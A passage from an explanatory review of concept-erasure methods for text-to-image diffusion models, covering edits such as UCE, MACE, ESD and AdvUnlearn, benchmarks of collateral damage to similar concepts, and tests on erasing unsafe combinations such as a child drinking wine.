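The symbol ᵀ means that a column of numbers is written as a row, so each product is a matrix, and ⁻¹ means the matrix inverse. The program applies this formula to both the keys and the values in the cross-attention layers in less than a minute.

When a user asks the edited model for a harbor in the style of Van Gogh, the text encoder produces the same embedding for his name as before. At the cross-attention layers, the new matrices turn that embedding into roughly the key and value that "art" used to have, so the rest of the network processes the prompt as a request for a harbor in the style of art. All other parameters are unchanged, so the network still contains whatever it had learned about painting like Van Gogh, but his name no longer activates it.

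Because the calculation takes little compute, a developer can edit many concepts at once. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues erased up to 1,000 artists. They tracked overall quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures the statistical distance between generated and real pictures, so lower is better. The original model scored 14.5, and the edited model scored 15.1 with 100 artists erased. With 500 erased, it scored 72.4 and its pictures no longer matched their prompts well.

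*MACE* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for erasing long lists of concepts. Its first step addresses an overlooked feature of Stable Diffusion's text encoder, in which each word's embedding also includes information from the words before it. In "an airplane over a harbor", for example, the embedding of "harbor" contains some information about the airplane. When the researchers replaced the embedding of "puppy" with that of the end-of-prompt marker, the model still drew a puppy. MACE therefore starts with a least-squares edit much like UCE's, but applies it to the surrounding words, so that their keys and values match those they would have if the prompt said "sky" instead of "airplane".

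Next, MACE trains a small add-on for each concept. The add-on is the product of two thin matrices, *B* and *D*, so the edited matrix becomes *W* + *BD*. Training reduces the attention that the concept's words receive where the concept appears in the picture. A final least-squares calculation merges up to 100 add-ons into one matrix.

The add-ons are trained mostly on the later steps of generation. To erase the actor Paul Walker without degrading images of other people called Paul, Lu and colleagues leave the early steps alone, because the picture is then only the vague outline of a face. Nie and colleagues instead target the early steps in their edit for underage drinking. The best time to intervene depends on what distinguishes the excluded class from its neighbors.

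### Steering while the model runs

A developer can also leave the parameters alone and change how the program uses them. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022) steers generation away from unwanted content as the picture forms. The simplest version of this idea adds a second term to classifier-free guidance:

Φ(*z*ₜ, ∅) + α · [Φ(*z*ₜ, *c*) − Φ(*z*ₜ, ∅)] − β · [Φ(*z*ₜ, *s*) − Φ(*z*ₜ, ∅)]

Here *c* is the user's encoded prompt, *s* is the encoded name of the unwanted concept, and β sets how hard the program steers away from it. ESD uses the result of the same arithmetic as a training target, which makes the steering permanent.

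Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Surgery*, intervene earlier, on the encoded prompt itself. Before generation starts, the program computes

*c*′ = *c* − ρ · (*s* − *s*₀)

where *s*₀ is the encoding of an empty prompt and ρ, between 0 and 1, estimates how strongly the concept is present. The estimate comes from the angle between *c* and the direction *s* − *s*₀. If ρ is below 0.5, the program leaves the prompt unchanged, so a request for a harbor by Monet should pass through untouched. To remove several concepts at once, the program encodes them together as one phrase. Subtracting "gull" and "sparrow" separately would remove what all birds have in common twice.

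Even with a perfectly cleaned prompt, the network can draw the unwanted concept because it has learned to associate it with something else in the prompt, as it might add trees to a road. Xiong and colleagues therefore add an optional check in which a detector examines the finished picture. If it finds the concept, the program subtracts more and generates the picture again. With this check, the number of exposed body parts that a nudity detector counted in pictures from 4,703 prompts fell from 751 to 1, compared with 149 for Safe Latent Diffusion. The result is impressive, but it is partly due to the detector, and the model itself is unchanged. Anyone who has the parameters can run the model without the subtraction or the check.

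### Training against adversarial prompts

After an edit to erase Van Gogh's style, a model may no longer produce it when prompted with "Van Gogh" but still produce it in response to some odd string of words that nobody tested. Adversarial training searches for such strings during the edit. *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents AdvUnlearn, which alternates between finding an altered prompt that restores the erased content and training the model not to produce that content from the new prompt either.

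On its own, this did a lot of damage. For nudity, adversarial prompts succeeded against 73% of cases with ordinary ESD and 43% with the adversarial version, but FID rose from 18.2 to 26.5. The researchers therefore train on

ESD loss(*c*ₐ) + γ · average of ‖Φ(*z*ₜ, *r*) − Φ₀(*z*ₜ, *r*)‖²

where *c*ₐ is the current adversarial prompt. The second term is a preserve term. It penalizes any change in the model's predictions for a list of ordinary prompts *r*, and γ sets its weight. Unlike the other parameter edits described here, AdvUnlearn changes the text encoder, which the researchers found more effective, and a developer can then plug the same edited encoder into other image models.

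Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, trace the remaining weakness to the choice of word. "Nudity" is only one member of a cluster that includes "naked", "sexual" and "erotic", and it may lie far from the middle. Their method searches for an artificial embedding *m* near the center of the cluster and builds ESD's target from *m* instead of the original word:

‖Φ(*z*ₜ, *c*ₐ) − *T*(*m*)‖² + (λ/2) · ‖θ − θ₀‖²

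*T*(*m*) is ESD's target with *m* in place of *c*, and θ and θ₀ are the edited and original parameters. The last term, weighted by λ, penalizes any change to the parameters and replaces the list of ordinary prompts. AEGIS applies this penalty only when erasing the concept and preserving the model would move the parameters in opposing directions.

An erasure method that works on one model can be much weaker on a newer version. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, three kinds of adversarial prompt produced nudity from a model edited with AEGIS in 12%, 8% and 4% of cases, compared with 88%, 73% and 70% for ESD. On version 2.1, which has a different text encoder and different training data, the AEGIS figures rose to 36%, 27% and 13%. Li and colleagues suggest that concepts are more entangled in the newer model.

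### The other methods of 2026

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *VisualErase* that earlier methods break the link between words and pictures but leave the model able to produce the pictures. They make pairs of pictures, such as a painting in Van Gogh's style and a realistic rendering of the same scene, and train the model to turn a noisy version of the first into the second. They train with both the prompt and an empty prompt so that the edit doesn't depend on text. They tested the method on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 model that much of the newest work still uses, and none of seven attacks recovered Van Gogh's style. The most successful attack recovered the singer Taylor Swift in 8% of cases and nudity in 0.1%. For the Van Gogh edit, FID rose only from 14.0 to 14.7.

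*Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues, 2026) limits how far the edit goes. One part of the training pushes the target's keys and values away from their old directions until the similarity falls below a threshold. Another part keeps their similarity to a generic substitute at or above 40% of its starting value. The method balanced erasure and preservation better than earlier methods for celebrities, styles and commercial characters on version 1.4, and about as well as the best earlier method for nudity. The researchers also applied it to FLUX, a newer model.

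Many older methods are harder to apply to newer models. Newer image models often use flow matching, in which the network predicts a direction from noise to picture instead of the noise itself. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) reports that ESD as published is incompatible with Stable Diffusion 3 for this reason. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) and *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) develop erasure for flow-matching models, and the latter describes a version of ESD adapted to flow matching. Other models build a picture piece by piece, much as a language model builds a text. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) explains that MACE cannot work on these models because it relies on the schedule of denoising steps, whereas UCE needs only the cross-attention matrices.

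### What a developer's own test can show

A typical test uses the erased name in simple prompts and counts how often a classifier still finds the concept. Xiong and colleagues also tried paraphrases that avoid the name, such as calling an airplane a jetliner. They erased ten object classes one at a time from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and averaged the results:

| Method | Concept still appears, simple prompts | Concept still appears, paraphrases | Other nine classes drawn correctly |
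|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 99.1% | 87.2% | 87.3% |
| ESD-x | 22.2% | 63.2% | 85.5% |
| ESD-u | 12.5% | 39.4% | 81.9% |
| Concept ablation | 3.3% | 47.6% | 85.5% |
| UCE | 2.3% | 28.2% | 85.5% |
| MACE | 0.4% | 13.8% | 79.1% |
| Semantic Surgery | 1.5% | 2.0% | 85.6% |

A developer who tested concept ablation only with simple prompts would report a success rate of almost 97%, but nearly half of paraphrased prompts still produced the erased concept. The paraphrases were ordinary descriptions that used different words, not deliberate attacks.

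Even if no prompt produces the erased content, the model may still be able to generate it. In Xiang and colleagues' tests, ordinary requests for Van Gogh's style succeeded 2% of the time after ESD and never after AdvUnlearn. A method that bypasses the prompt recovered the style in 60% of cases after ESD and 68% after AdvUnlearn, compared with 76% on the original model. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues had claimed that nobody could circumvent ESD even with access to the parameters, but this was wrong, as the later section on recovery tests describes.

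Scores from different papers are also hard to compare. The original ESD paper counted 134 pictures with exposed body parts after erasure, while Xiong and colleagues counted 55 exposed parts for the same method and benchmark. Against AdvUnlearn's erasure of Van Gogh, the same attack succeeded 38% of the time in Li and colleagues' tests but 2% in Xiang and colleagues'. Li and colleagues applied AdvUnlearn to the denoising network to keep the comparison equal, although its inventors recommend the text encoder. This probably explains much of the gap, and it is a good reason to distrust the scores any paper reports for competing methods.

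Even the best of these results is far from the standard of one success in 21 million attempts. One detection in 4,703 pictures is a rate more than 4,000 times higher. A developer can fairly conclude from such a test only that the named concept has stopped appearing, or nearly so, for the kinds of prompt tested.

### How the lists set the boundary

The developer mostly decides in advance where an erasure method separates Van Gogh's style from Monet's, by choosing the words to erase, the substitute and the concepts to preserve. Chatthee and colleagues call the choice of substitute "inherently subjective". For example, a developer erasing Barack Obama could have the model draw a person, an African American or a U.S. president instead, and each choice keeps a different part of the original concept.

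UCE's equation shows how much the preserve list matters. Take one artist to erase, with embedding *e* and substitute *g*, and replace the list with a general penalty λ‖*W* − *W*₀‖² (the sum of squared changes to the matrix), which resists all changes equally. The solution then treats any other embedding *u* as follows:

*W* *u* = *W*₀ *u* + [(*e* · *u*) / (λ + *e* · *e*)] · *W*₀(*g* − *e*)

The last factor is the full shift from "Van Gogh" to "art", and the fraction in square brackets is the share of that shift applied to *u*. For embeddings of length 1 and λ = 0.1, the embedding for "Van Gogh" gets 91% of the shift. Another painter whose embedding has a similarity (*e* · *u*) of 0.6 to Van Gogh's gets 55%, even though the edit wasn't meant to erase that painter. An embedding with zero similarity doesn't shift at all.

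If the developer adds the second painter to the preserve list, that painter's share drops from 55% to 7%, while Van Gogh's drops only from 91% to 87%. That is an excellent tradeoff, but only for painters on the list. This limit may help explain why UCE, with 100 artists erased, scored an FID of 15.1 in the UCE paper's test, where the preserve list held the other 900 artists, but 77.7 in the comparison that Xiong and colleagues report.

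Methods without a preserve list still involve the same decision in another form. ESD's formula mentions only the target, and *CRCE* (2025) objects that it therefore ignores which related concepts should be removed with the target and which should stay. With AEGIS, the original model's clusters largely determine what counts as the same concept. This helps with synonyms, but a cluster in a model trained on internet pictures need not match a legal or moral category. If "child" and "wine" are both on the preserve list and only some phrase for the pair is on the list to change, the result depends on how the model encodes the pair, which is the subject of the tests on combinations.

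A longer list cannot solve every case. Suppose the painter to preserve has a similarity of 0.99 to Van Gogh. With the same λ and both painters listed, the erased one moves 52% of the way and the preserved one 43%, so the edit barely separates them. A smaller λ would separate them more, but it would also protect unlisted concepts less. Age thresholds probably resemble this case, since a model is unlikely to encode "17" and "18" very differently.

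## Benchmarks of collateral damage: what erasure does to similar concepts

After a developer erases the concept "cat" from an image model, the model may still draw kittens, or it may no longer draw tigers. Prompting the edited model for a cat reveals neither error, so several groups have built benchmarks that also test synonyms, subclasses and similar concepts. Most of this work uses Stable Diffusion 1.4 and harmless objects.

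### Cats, kittens and tigers

*Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) introduced EraseBench, which covers more than 100 concepts and four types of similarity. A similar concept may look like the erased one (tigers, for cats), share its artistic style (Cézanne, for Van Gogh), belong to the same narrow category (koi, for goldfish) or usually be paired with it (the moon, for the sun). The researchers erased each main concept with five methods, generated ten pictures per prompt, and classified them with CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text.

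Among similar-looking objects, the unedited model drew the target concept recognizably 86.5% of the time and its neighbors 85.0%. UCE lowered the rate for neighbors only to 82.7%, but the model still drew the erased concept 41.8% of the time and synonyms such as "kitten" 68.3%. Receler, which trains small add-ons against adversarial prompts, lowered the rate for the erased concept to 8.1% and for synonyms to 20.0%, but it also lowered the rate for neighbors to 65.4%. ESD, MACE and AdvUnlearn reduced the rate for neighbors about as much as Receler did, and erased less.

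The results were worse for artists. The unedited model recognizably imitated the neighboring artists 69.0% of the time, compared with 22.8% after erasure with Receler and 27.4% after AdvUnlearn. Eleven people who compared pictures of neighboring concepts from before and after erasure with UCE tended to prefer the originals, so a tiger may look worse even if the classifier still recognizes it.

Amara and colleagues used an empty prompt wherever a method needed a substitute for the erased concept, and kept each method's default preserve list. A developer who chose both carefully might do better, though the researchers' own attempt had mixed results. When they erased "cat" and added tigers, panthers and other relatives to the preserve list one by one, the pictures of those relatives improved but stayed below the original quality, and the model gradually began generating cats again. The same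 effect follows from UCE's equation when two concepts have very similar embeddings, because protecting one also preserves the other.

### Damage stays close to the erased concept

In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) erased 25 concepts one at a time and measured how well the model could still draw the others. The concepts came from five families, including dog breeds, vehicles and musical instruments. Erasing the English springer, a breed of spaniel, with an empty prompt as the substitute removed it completely and sharply reduced the model's ability to draw the other four breeds, but had little effect on most of the vehicles and instruments. Erasing one concept could also hurt a second more than erasing the second hurt the first.

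Oboes and bell cotes (small rooftop structures that hold bells) were exceptions. The original model drew them correctly only about 60% of the time, and erasing almost any concept, even Taylor Swift or Van Gogh, made the results worse. Stable Diffusion 2.1 showed the same effect for projectors and bell cotes. A benchmark of common objects will therefore understate the harm to concepts the model already draws unreliably.

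The damage to similar concepts depends heavily on which substitute replaces the erased concept. Bui and colleagues tried seven substitutes for each erased concept. Synonyms did the least damage but also erased the least, since a "waste collection vehicle" is still a garbage truck. Unrelated concepts did about as much damage as an empty prompt. The best substitute in all five families was a closely related concept, such as a moving van for a garbage truck or another spaniel for the springer.

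Their method, AGE, finds such a substitute automatically. Training adjusts the edited network Φ to make the following sum small, while a search looks for the substitute *a* that makes it large:

‖Φ(*z*ₜ, *c*) − Φ₀(*z*ₜ, *a*)‖² + λ · ‖Φ(*z*ₜ, *a*) − Φ₀(*z*ₜ, *a*)‖²

As before, *c* is the concept to erase and Φ₀ is the original network, while λ balances the two terms. The first term is large when *a* differs from *c*, which rules out synonyms. The second is large when the edit disturbs *a*, which favors concepts closely related to *c* because the edit disturbs them most. Training then reduces the second term, which protects the concepts that the edit would otherwise damage.

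In a test that erased five object classes at once and kept five others, a classifier listed the erased object among its top five guesses for 4.3% of AGE's pictures. The kept objects scored 95.6%, against 97.6% before the edit. UCE erased perfectly, but its kept objects scored only 49.5%. AGE's preservation is a big improvement over UCE's, but the ten classes included objects as dissimilar as churches, French horns and garbage trucks, so the result is little evidence of how well AGE would separate similar classes, such as two breeds of spaniel.

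### Subclasses, compounds and leaking colors

The Side Effect Evaluation (SEE) benchmark, from Saha and colleagues, combines each of 79 everyday objects with sizes, colors and materials. This gives 64 prompts per object, from "car" to "a small red wooden car". SEE measures side effects along three axes.

The first axis is the effect on neighbors. Erasing "car" should remove all 64 kinds of car and nothing else. The unedited model drew the requested object about 92% of the time. After erasure with each of six methods, the variants that should have disappeared still appeared in 23% to 35% of pictures. The two best methods, AdvUnlearn and RECE, left 23% to 25%. RECE extends UCE by searching for embeddings that bring the concept back and removing those too. At a 25% rate, someone making independent attempts has a 95% chance of getting the erased object within 11 tries. Accuracy on everything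 that should have stayed fell to between 53% and 68%, with the largest losses among the concepts closest to the target. After "blue couch" was erased, for example, the model could no longer draw a blue chair, whichever method was used.

The second axis is hierarchy. Saha and colleagues erased broad categories such as "vehicle" and then prompted the models for members of those categories, such as a car or a bicycle. In seven of the eleven categories, every method still produced the erased content more than 80% of the time. A model with "food" erased did not respond to the word "food" but generated a large pizza when prompted for one. This is a problem for safety because a developer usually wants to exclude a whole category, and these methods mostly removed only the model's response to the category's name.

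The third axis is attribute leakage. If the developer has erased couches and the prompt asks for a blue couch and a potted plant, the model may make the plant blue. The unedited model made this kind of mistake in about 35% of pictures, and the rate rose to between 52% and 62% after erasure. In one example, a model with "bench" erased was prompted for a wooden bench and a bird, and it produced a wooden bird.

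Listing every variant of a concept for erasure helped only when the methods erased them gradually. When Saha and colleagues erased all 63 compound versions of "couch" at once, the models still drew couches. Erasing them one after another was much more effective.

### Using a dictionary to find the target

An obvious remedy for the failures on hierarchy is to give the program a list of what counts as a vehicle. *Compositional Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery* (Dai, Zou and colleagues, 2026) does roughly this. Its method, HGSS, builds on Semantic Surgery but changes how the program decides which words to subtract from the encoded prompt.

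If the developer has erased "mammal" and a user asks for "a poodle running in the park", the program first checks whether any phrase in the prompt matches the target's name. None does, so it searches WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific, finds "poodle" below "mammal", and treats it as part of the target. The search ignores very general entries such as "object", which would otherwise make cars and apples count as related. For names missing from WordNet, such as brands and artistic styles, the program uses CLIP similarity instead.

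By contrast, "baseball bat" should stay in a prompt for "a baseball bat on the kitchen counter." WordNet lists a bat as a mammal, so a program that looked up single words would delete the baseball bat. HGSS checks the whole compound first and keeps the phrase because a baseball bat isn't a kind of mammal. Some cases have no good solution. If the developer has erased "rose" and the user asks for a flower, the model might draw a rose, but subtracting "flower" would also remove tulips.

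After the subtraction, HGSS makes small corrections during the early steps of generation to keep each remaining adjective attached to its noun. On SEE's hierarchy test, the average evasion rate fell from 29.54% with Semantic Surgery (run without its optional image detector) to 10.02%. The six methods that edit the model's parameters had rates between 81% and 84%. In percentage points, evasion fell most for electronic devices, from 35.16% to 2.34%. For indoor objects, many of which have compound names, it fell only from 31.47% to 25.45%, because the rule that preserves the baseball bat also lets some targets through.

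This precision comes with some damage to related concepts. When Dai and colleagues added the dictionary step alone, the score for preserving related concepts fell from 31.2% to 21.4%, and the adjective corrections brought it back to 30.0%. These scores can't be compared with the 53% to 68% for methods that edit parameters, because the researchers built the preserve set differently. It is therefore unclear how much of the low evasion comes from suppressing too much. On a second benchmark, which erased 20 kinds of object, accuracy on the other objects fell from 98.3% with Semantic Surgery to 94.6% with HGSS. Generation also takes about 1.3 times as long. When a prompt named the erased object alongside another one, the erased object still appeared 41% of the time, compared with 24% for RECE.

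### Counting, placing and combining

An edit can also damage abilities that aren't tied to any subject, such as counting and placing objects. Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026), in *Erasure or Erosion?*, removed nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 17 methods or variants, then asked for innocent scenes such as "a green banana and a brown dog". The unedited model drew both of two requested objects in 35% of cases and the right number of objects in 28%. Averaged over the edited models, these figures fell to 22% and 23%. The unedited model placed objects correctly only 3% of the time on one benchmark, so the drop to 2% means little, but spatial layout suffered most on a second benchmark with a finer score.

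Three of the methods practically destroyed the model, which pulls the averages down. AdvUnlearn is more worrying because its damage is easy to miss. The model it produced still drew single objects as well as the original, and its FID, the usual measure of picture quality, rose only from 17.9 to 18.5, but its success rate with two objects fell from 35% to 20%. Such a model would also draw fewer forbidden pairs of allowed concepts, simply because it is worse at drawing two objects together. This damage may also help explain why SEE, with its many compound prompts, found wider losses than Bui and colleagues did.

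Komaei Koma and colleagues describe a consistent trade-off between erasing nudity and keeping these abilities, but their results are less consistent. ACE removed nudity from 99.5% of the test prompts and matched the original model's average on both composition benchmarks. MACE removed it from only 89.5% and damaged composition much more. ACE's losses appeared on harmless prompts that resembled the erased ones. When the researchers rewrote the nudity prompts to be harmless, changing "a naked man" to "a man", ACE's pictures matched their prompts 15% less well than the original model's. UCE lost only 2% on those prompts but removed nudity from only 93.5% of the originals. The test used just 200 prompts, without deliberate attacks, so these removal rates probably overstate how well every method works.

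### Is the trade-off fundamental?

Wang and colleagues think it is. Their theorem ties damage to the overlap between concepts. They tested erasure with prompts that name the concept and with indirect ones, such as "a jockey at the racetrack", which usually produces a horse. With STEREO, the most thorough of the 13 methods they tested, the erased concept still appeared for 3.5% of indirect prompts, but the model kept only 18% of its performance on similar concepts. With SEOT, a gentler method that edits the encoded prompt, the model kept 85%, but the erased concept appeared for 24.5% of indirect prompts. Three methods designed to protect other concepts balanced the two aims better, but none achieved both.

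Newer models may still have this problem. FLUX's text encoder shows no measurable overlap between the tested concepts, yet Wang and colleagues still found damage concentrated on similar concepts. The overlap can therefore arise in the denoising network, where a better text encoder wouldn't remove it. *Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion, based on the limited capacity of these networks, which have to use the same parameters for many concepts.

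EraseBench provides some evidence that the methods are to blame for the damage to similar concepts. ESD left the erased object in 24.5% of pictures and Receler in 8.1%, yet neighboring concepts scored about 65% with both. If the damage depended only on how thoroughly a method erases, ESD should have done less of it. Recent methods have also improved erasure and preservation together. *SELECT* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) took an existing erasure method, SPEED, and changed only its inputs. It replaced the empty substitute with a "sibling" that belongs to the same category as the target but lacks its defining features, and put other siblings on the preserve list. Averaged over nine objects, the erased concept's score fell from 45.9% to 0.5%, while its neighbors' scores rose slightly. However, a language model proposed both the siblings to protect and the neighbors to test, so the two lists may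 overlap.

Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. They erased one dog breed or one flower and checked the effect on the others. Their method, NLCE, weakens the target's direction in the network's cross-attention layers and adds back some of what the target shares with similar concepts. It then removes any remaining traces of the target from the part of the image where they appear.

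The table shows the share of pictures in which a classifier recognized the requested concept. The classifiers and concepts differ between studies, so the figures are comparable only within each study.

| Study | Method | Erased | Close | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amara and colleagues | No erasure | 86.5% | 85.0% | not given |
| | UCE | 41.8% | 82.7% | not given |
| | Receler | 8.1% | 65.4% | not given |
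| Bui and colleagues | UCE | 0% | not given | 49.5% |
| | AGE | 4.3% | not given | 95.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | SPEED, empty substitute | 45.9% | 91.4% | 94.6% |
| | SPEED with SELECT | 0.5% | 92.5% | 97.0% |
| Shi and colleagues | MACE | 0–4% | 43–59% | not given |
| | NLCE | 0–16% | 76–84% | not given |

Much of the damage in the older results was avoidable. Damage to unrelated concepts seems to be a flaw of particular methods, since AGE and SELECT nearly eliminate it. Damage to close neighbors has shrunk too, but the best figures come from tests whose prompts use the target's name or a synonym. Wang and colleagues' harder test also includes indirect prompts, and no method has yet passed it without damaging the neighbors. Some damage is probably unavoidable when two concepts share most of their features, though nobody has shown how small it could be. For now, if the excluded and permitted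 classes are as similar as two dog breeds, a developer can expect to lose roughly a sixth to a quarter of the model's accuracy on the neighbors, even with a method built to protect them.

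## Tests on combinations: removing the pair while keeping its parts

To exclude pictures of a child drinking wine, a developer has to remove the pair but keep both parts. Zhang and colleagues define such a forbidden combination with a function F, which equals 1 for a safe picture and 0 for an unsafe one. Two concepts *v*₁ and *v*₂ form an unsafe combination for a model G if

F(*v*₁) = 1, F(*v*₂) = 1 and F(G(*v*₁ ⊕ *v*₂)) = 0

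where G(*v*₁ ⊕ *v*₂) is the picture the model makes when it joins them. F stands for an ideal judge who agrees with platform policies and human opinion. No such judge exists, so every test uses a panel of people or a classifier instead, and the results depend on that choice.

Nie and colleagues define the task by theme instead. A combination is a set of concepts joined by "and", *c*₁ ∧ *c*₂ ∧ … ∧ *c*ₖ, and the developer has to suppress every combination that expresses a theme such as underage drinking, although nobody has a complete list of them. (The "compositional concept erasure" that Dai and colleagues study is a different task, removing one object from a prompt that also names others.)

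### How CoGFD separates the parts

Nie and colleagues' method, CoGFD, first builds a list of combinations and then edits the model. Two instances of the language model GPT-4 write the list as a graph, one proposing entries and the other checking them. For the starting phrase "kids drink wine", the graph records the parts (kid, drink, wine), an equivalent phrase ("children consume wine") and narrower phrases such as "minor imbibes wine". The first instance once proposed "youth drinks beverage", and the second changed it to "youth drinks alcoholic beverages". Without that correction, the edit would also have targeted teenagers drinking lemonade. CoGFD then expands some of the new phrases in the same way.

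The edit needs a measure of how far the edited network Φ has moved from the original Φ₀ on a prompt *p*:

*D*(*p*) = Σ ‖Φ(*z*ₜ, *p*) − Φ₀(*z*ₜ, *p*)‖

The sum runs over the early, noisiest steps of generation, which settle what the picture contains. Training then minimizes

*L* = α · exp(−*D*(pair)) + (1 − α) · exp(*D*(part 1) + … + *D*(part *k*))

The first term shrinks as the network's prediction for the pair moves away from the original, and the second grows if its predictions for the parts move too. Nie and colleagues set α to 0.1 and train only the cross-attention layers.

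With these settings, training can lower the loss below its starting value only if it leaves the parts almost unchanged. The two networks are identical before training, so every *D* is zero and *L* = 0.1 + 0.9 = 1. Changing the pair can lower the first term by at most 0.1. The second term cancels that reduction once the parts have moved by about 0.105 in total, since 0.9 · exp(0.105) ≈ 1.

However, the loss doesn't specify what the model should draw instead of the pair. It also protects only the separate parts, so a harmless combination, such as a child with a glass of juice, gets no direct protection.

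### Results on harmless pairs

Nie and colleagues mostly tested harmless pairs of an object and a painting style, such as a cat in sketch style, which they erased from Stable Diffusion 1.5. The CLIP score, which measures how well pictures match their prompts, fell from 33.1 to 22.4 for the erased pairs but only from 31.4 to 29.8 for their parts.

The timing of the edit mattered. Editing the last quarter of the denoising steps instead of the first left the pair's score at 31.0. Editing only the first 1% of steps gave scores of 23.1 for the pair and 30.1 for the parts, nearly as good as editing the first quarter.

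The graph also affected the results. When the researchers left out the links from each pair to its parts, the parts' score dropped to 25.0. When they left out equivalent phrases, the pair's score fell only to 27.7.

A CLIP score of 22.4 doesn't tell a developer how often a sketch of a cat still appears. In another test, the researchers erased 100 pairs of ten objects and ten styles, training each model until a classifier recognized neither the object nor the style in pictures of the erased pair. They then asked for combinations that shared one part with it:

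| Method | Erased object in another style: object recognized | Another object in the erased style: style recognized |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| CoGFD | 93.7% | 92.2% |
| SalUn | 91.6% | 42.8% |
| UCE | 87.3% | 73.1% |
| FMN | 69.4% | 89.7% |
| ESD | 47.5% | 41.1% |

SalUn edits only the parameters most involved in producing the target, and FMN weakens the attention that the target's words receive. SalUn mostly kept the cat and lost the sketch style, while FMN did more damage to the cat. Both removed the pair largely by damaging one of its parts. Losing either the cat or the sketch style from the erased pair would be enough to prevent a sketch of a cat, so the stopping rule was stricter than the task requires, and a looser one might have done less damage.

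The objects, styles and classifiers came from *UnlearnCanvas* (2024), a benchmark that had already tested nine methods on such pairs. ESD prevented the pair in 91.4% of pictures, but afterward the model produced the same style with other objects only 4.9% of the time and the same object in other styles only 14.7% of the time. With SalUn, those two figures were 62.5% and 70.9%, but it prevented the pair in only 42.2% of pictures. *UnlearnCanvas* attributes ESD's result to its use of a single prompt, which doesn't show the method where the target ends. ESD did much worse there than in Nie and colleagues' table, so the outcome evidently depends on details such as when training stops.

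Nie and colleagues built a dataset of harmful themes called HarmfulCmb, with 100 combinations for each of ten themes. Five themes concern minors (drinking, smoking, weapons, driving and labor), and the others include drunk driving and smoking during pregnancy. For each theme, the researchers edited the model using one combination, then generated five pictures for each of the other 99. People judged whether these 495 pictures fit the theme. On all ten themes, the model produced fewer pictures that fit the theme when edited with CoGFD than with any of the five other methods tested.

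This design comes closest to what a developer needs because it tests whether an edit based on one phrase carries over to phrases nobody supplied. But the comparison favors CoGFD, which expanded the phrase into a list, while the other methods received only the phrase itself. A developer could give UCE a longer list too. Versions of GPT-4 wrote both CoGFD's list and the test combinations, so the two probably overlap.

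Erasing "child and flowers" did little damage to ordinary pictures. The FID on everyday scenes rose from 14.55 to 14.91, compared with 15.21 for ESD and 15.73 for UCE.

### Giving the pair its own features

CoGFD has to separate a pair inside a network that may have no distinct internal representation of it. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) first builds such a representation with a sparse autoencoder. This auxiliary network rewrites the image model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. An ordinary sparse autoencoder may use the same features for a cartoon dog and a cartoon flower, so suppressing the dog also damages the flower.

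To prevent this, Kim and colleagues train the autoencoder on labeled examples. Training pulls together activations from the same pair and pushes apart activations from different pairs, and the push has four times the weight if the two pairs share an object or a style. The program then finds the features that respond strongly to "dogs in cartoon style" and weakly to everything else. During generation, it multiplies those features by a negative number and passes the result back to the image model.

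On the *UnlearnCanvas* pairs, this method prevented 94.1% of the target pictures. The model still produced the same style with other objects 93.5% of the time and the same object in other styles 91.7% of the time. An earlier method that also used a sparse autoencoder, but without the extra separation, scored 63.0%, 17.0% and 75.8% on the same three measures. Kim and colleagues also tested combinations of nudity with an attribute of the person shown, and report suppressing either nude men or nude women while keeping the other.

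This is strong evidence that a developer can remove a pair and keep its parts when both parts are visible and labeled. But the conditions were unusually favorable. The base model had trained on the benchmark's pictures, in which every object and style has a clean label. Training the autoencoder for pairs took 69 hours on one graphics processor, and the researchers tuned the suppression strength separately for each of 50 target pairs.

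At the remaining 5.9%, a person who makes 50 independent attempts still has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. As with Semantic Surgery, anyone who has the parameters can switch the method off.

### An outside test with 51 pairs

Zhang and colleagues named their test TwoHamsters because hamsters live peacefully alone but fight when housed together. To find pairs, they had a language model take on personas of different occupations, faiths and ages and propose combinations that might be offensive or dangerous. Experts kept 51 of these pairs. Another language model wrote about 100,000 candidate prompts, and after automatic and human checks the test had 20,073. Of these, 5,851 are text prompts for an unsafe pair, and the rest are for single items, harmless combinations or edits to existing pictures.

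The researchers tested 13 image models and used a trained classifier to judge the pictures. A picture counts as a failure only if both items appear and the result is unsafe. If *A* is the share of prompts for which both items appear, and *U* is the share of those pictures that are unsafe, then

defense rate = 1 − *A* · *U*

conditional defense rate = 1 − *U*

The conditional rate removes the advantage that weaker models gain by failing to draw both items, which lowers *A*.

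| Model | Both items appear | Defense rate | Conditional defense rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 48.6% | 58.5% | 14.7% |
| SDXL | 76.8% | 28.5% | 6.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 93.4% | 9.5% | 3.1% |
| FLUX.1 | 99.35% | 1.57% | 0.93% |
| GPT-image-2 (510 prompts) | 87.8% | 16.0% | 4.2% |

Stable Diffusion 1.4, the oldest model here, has by far the highest defense rate, 58.5%, mostly because it often fails to draw both items. That happened in 51.4% of cases, and in only 7.1% did it draw both and produce a safe picture. Models have lost this accidental protection as they have become better at following prompts.

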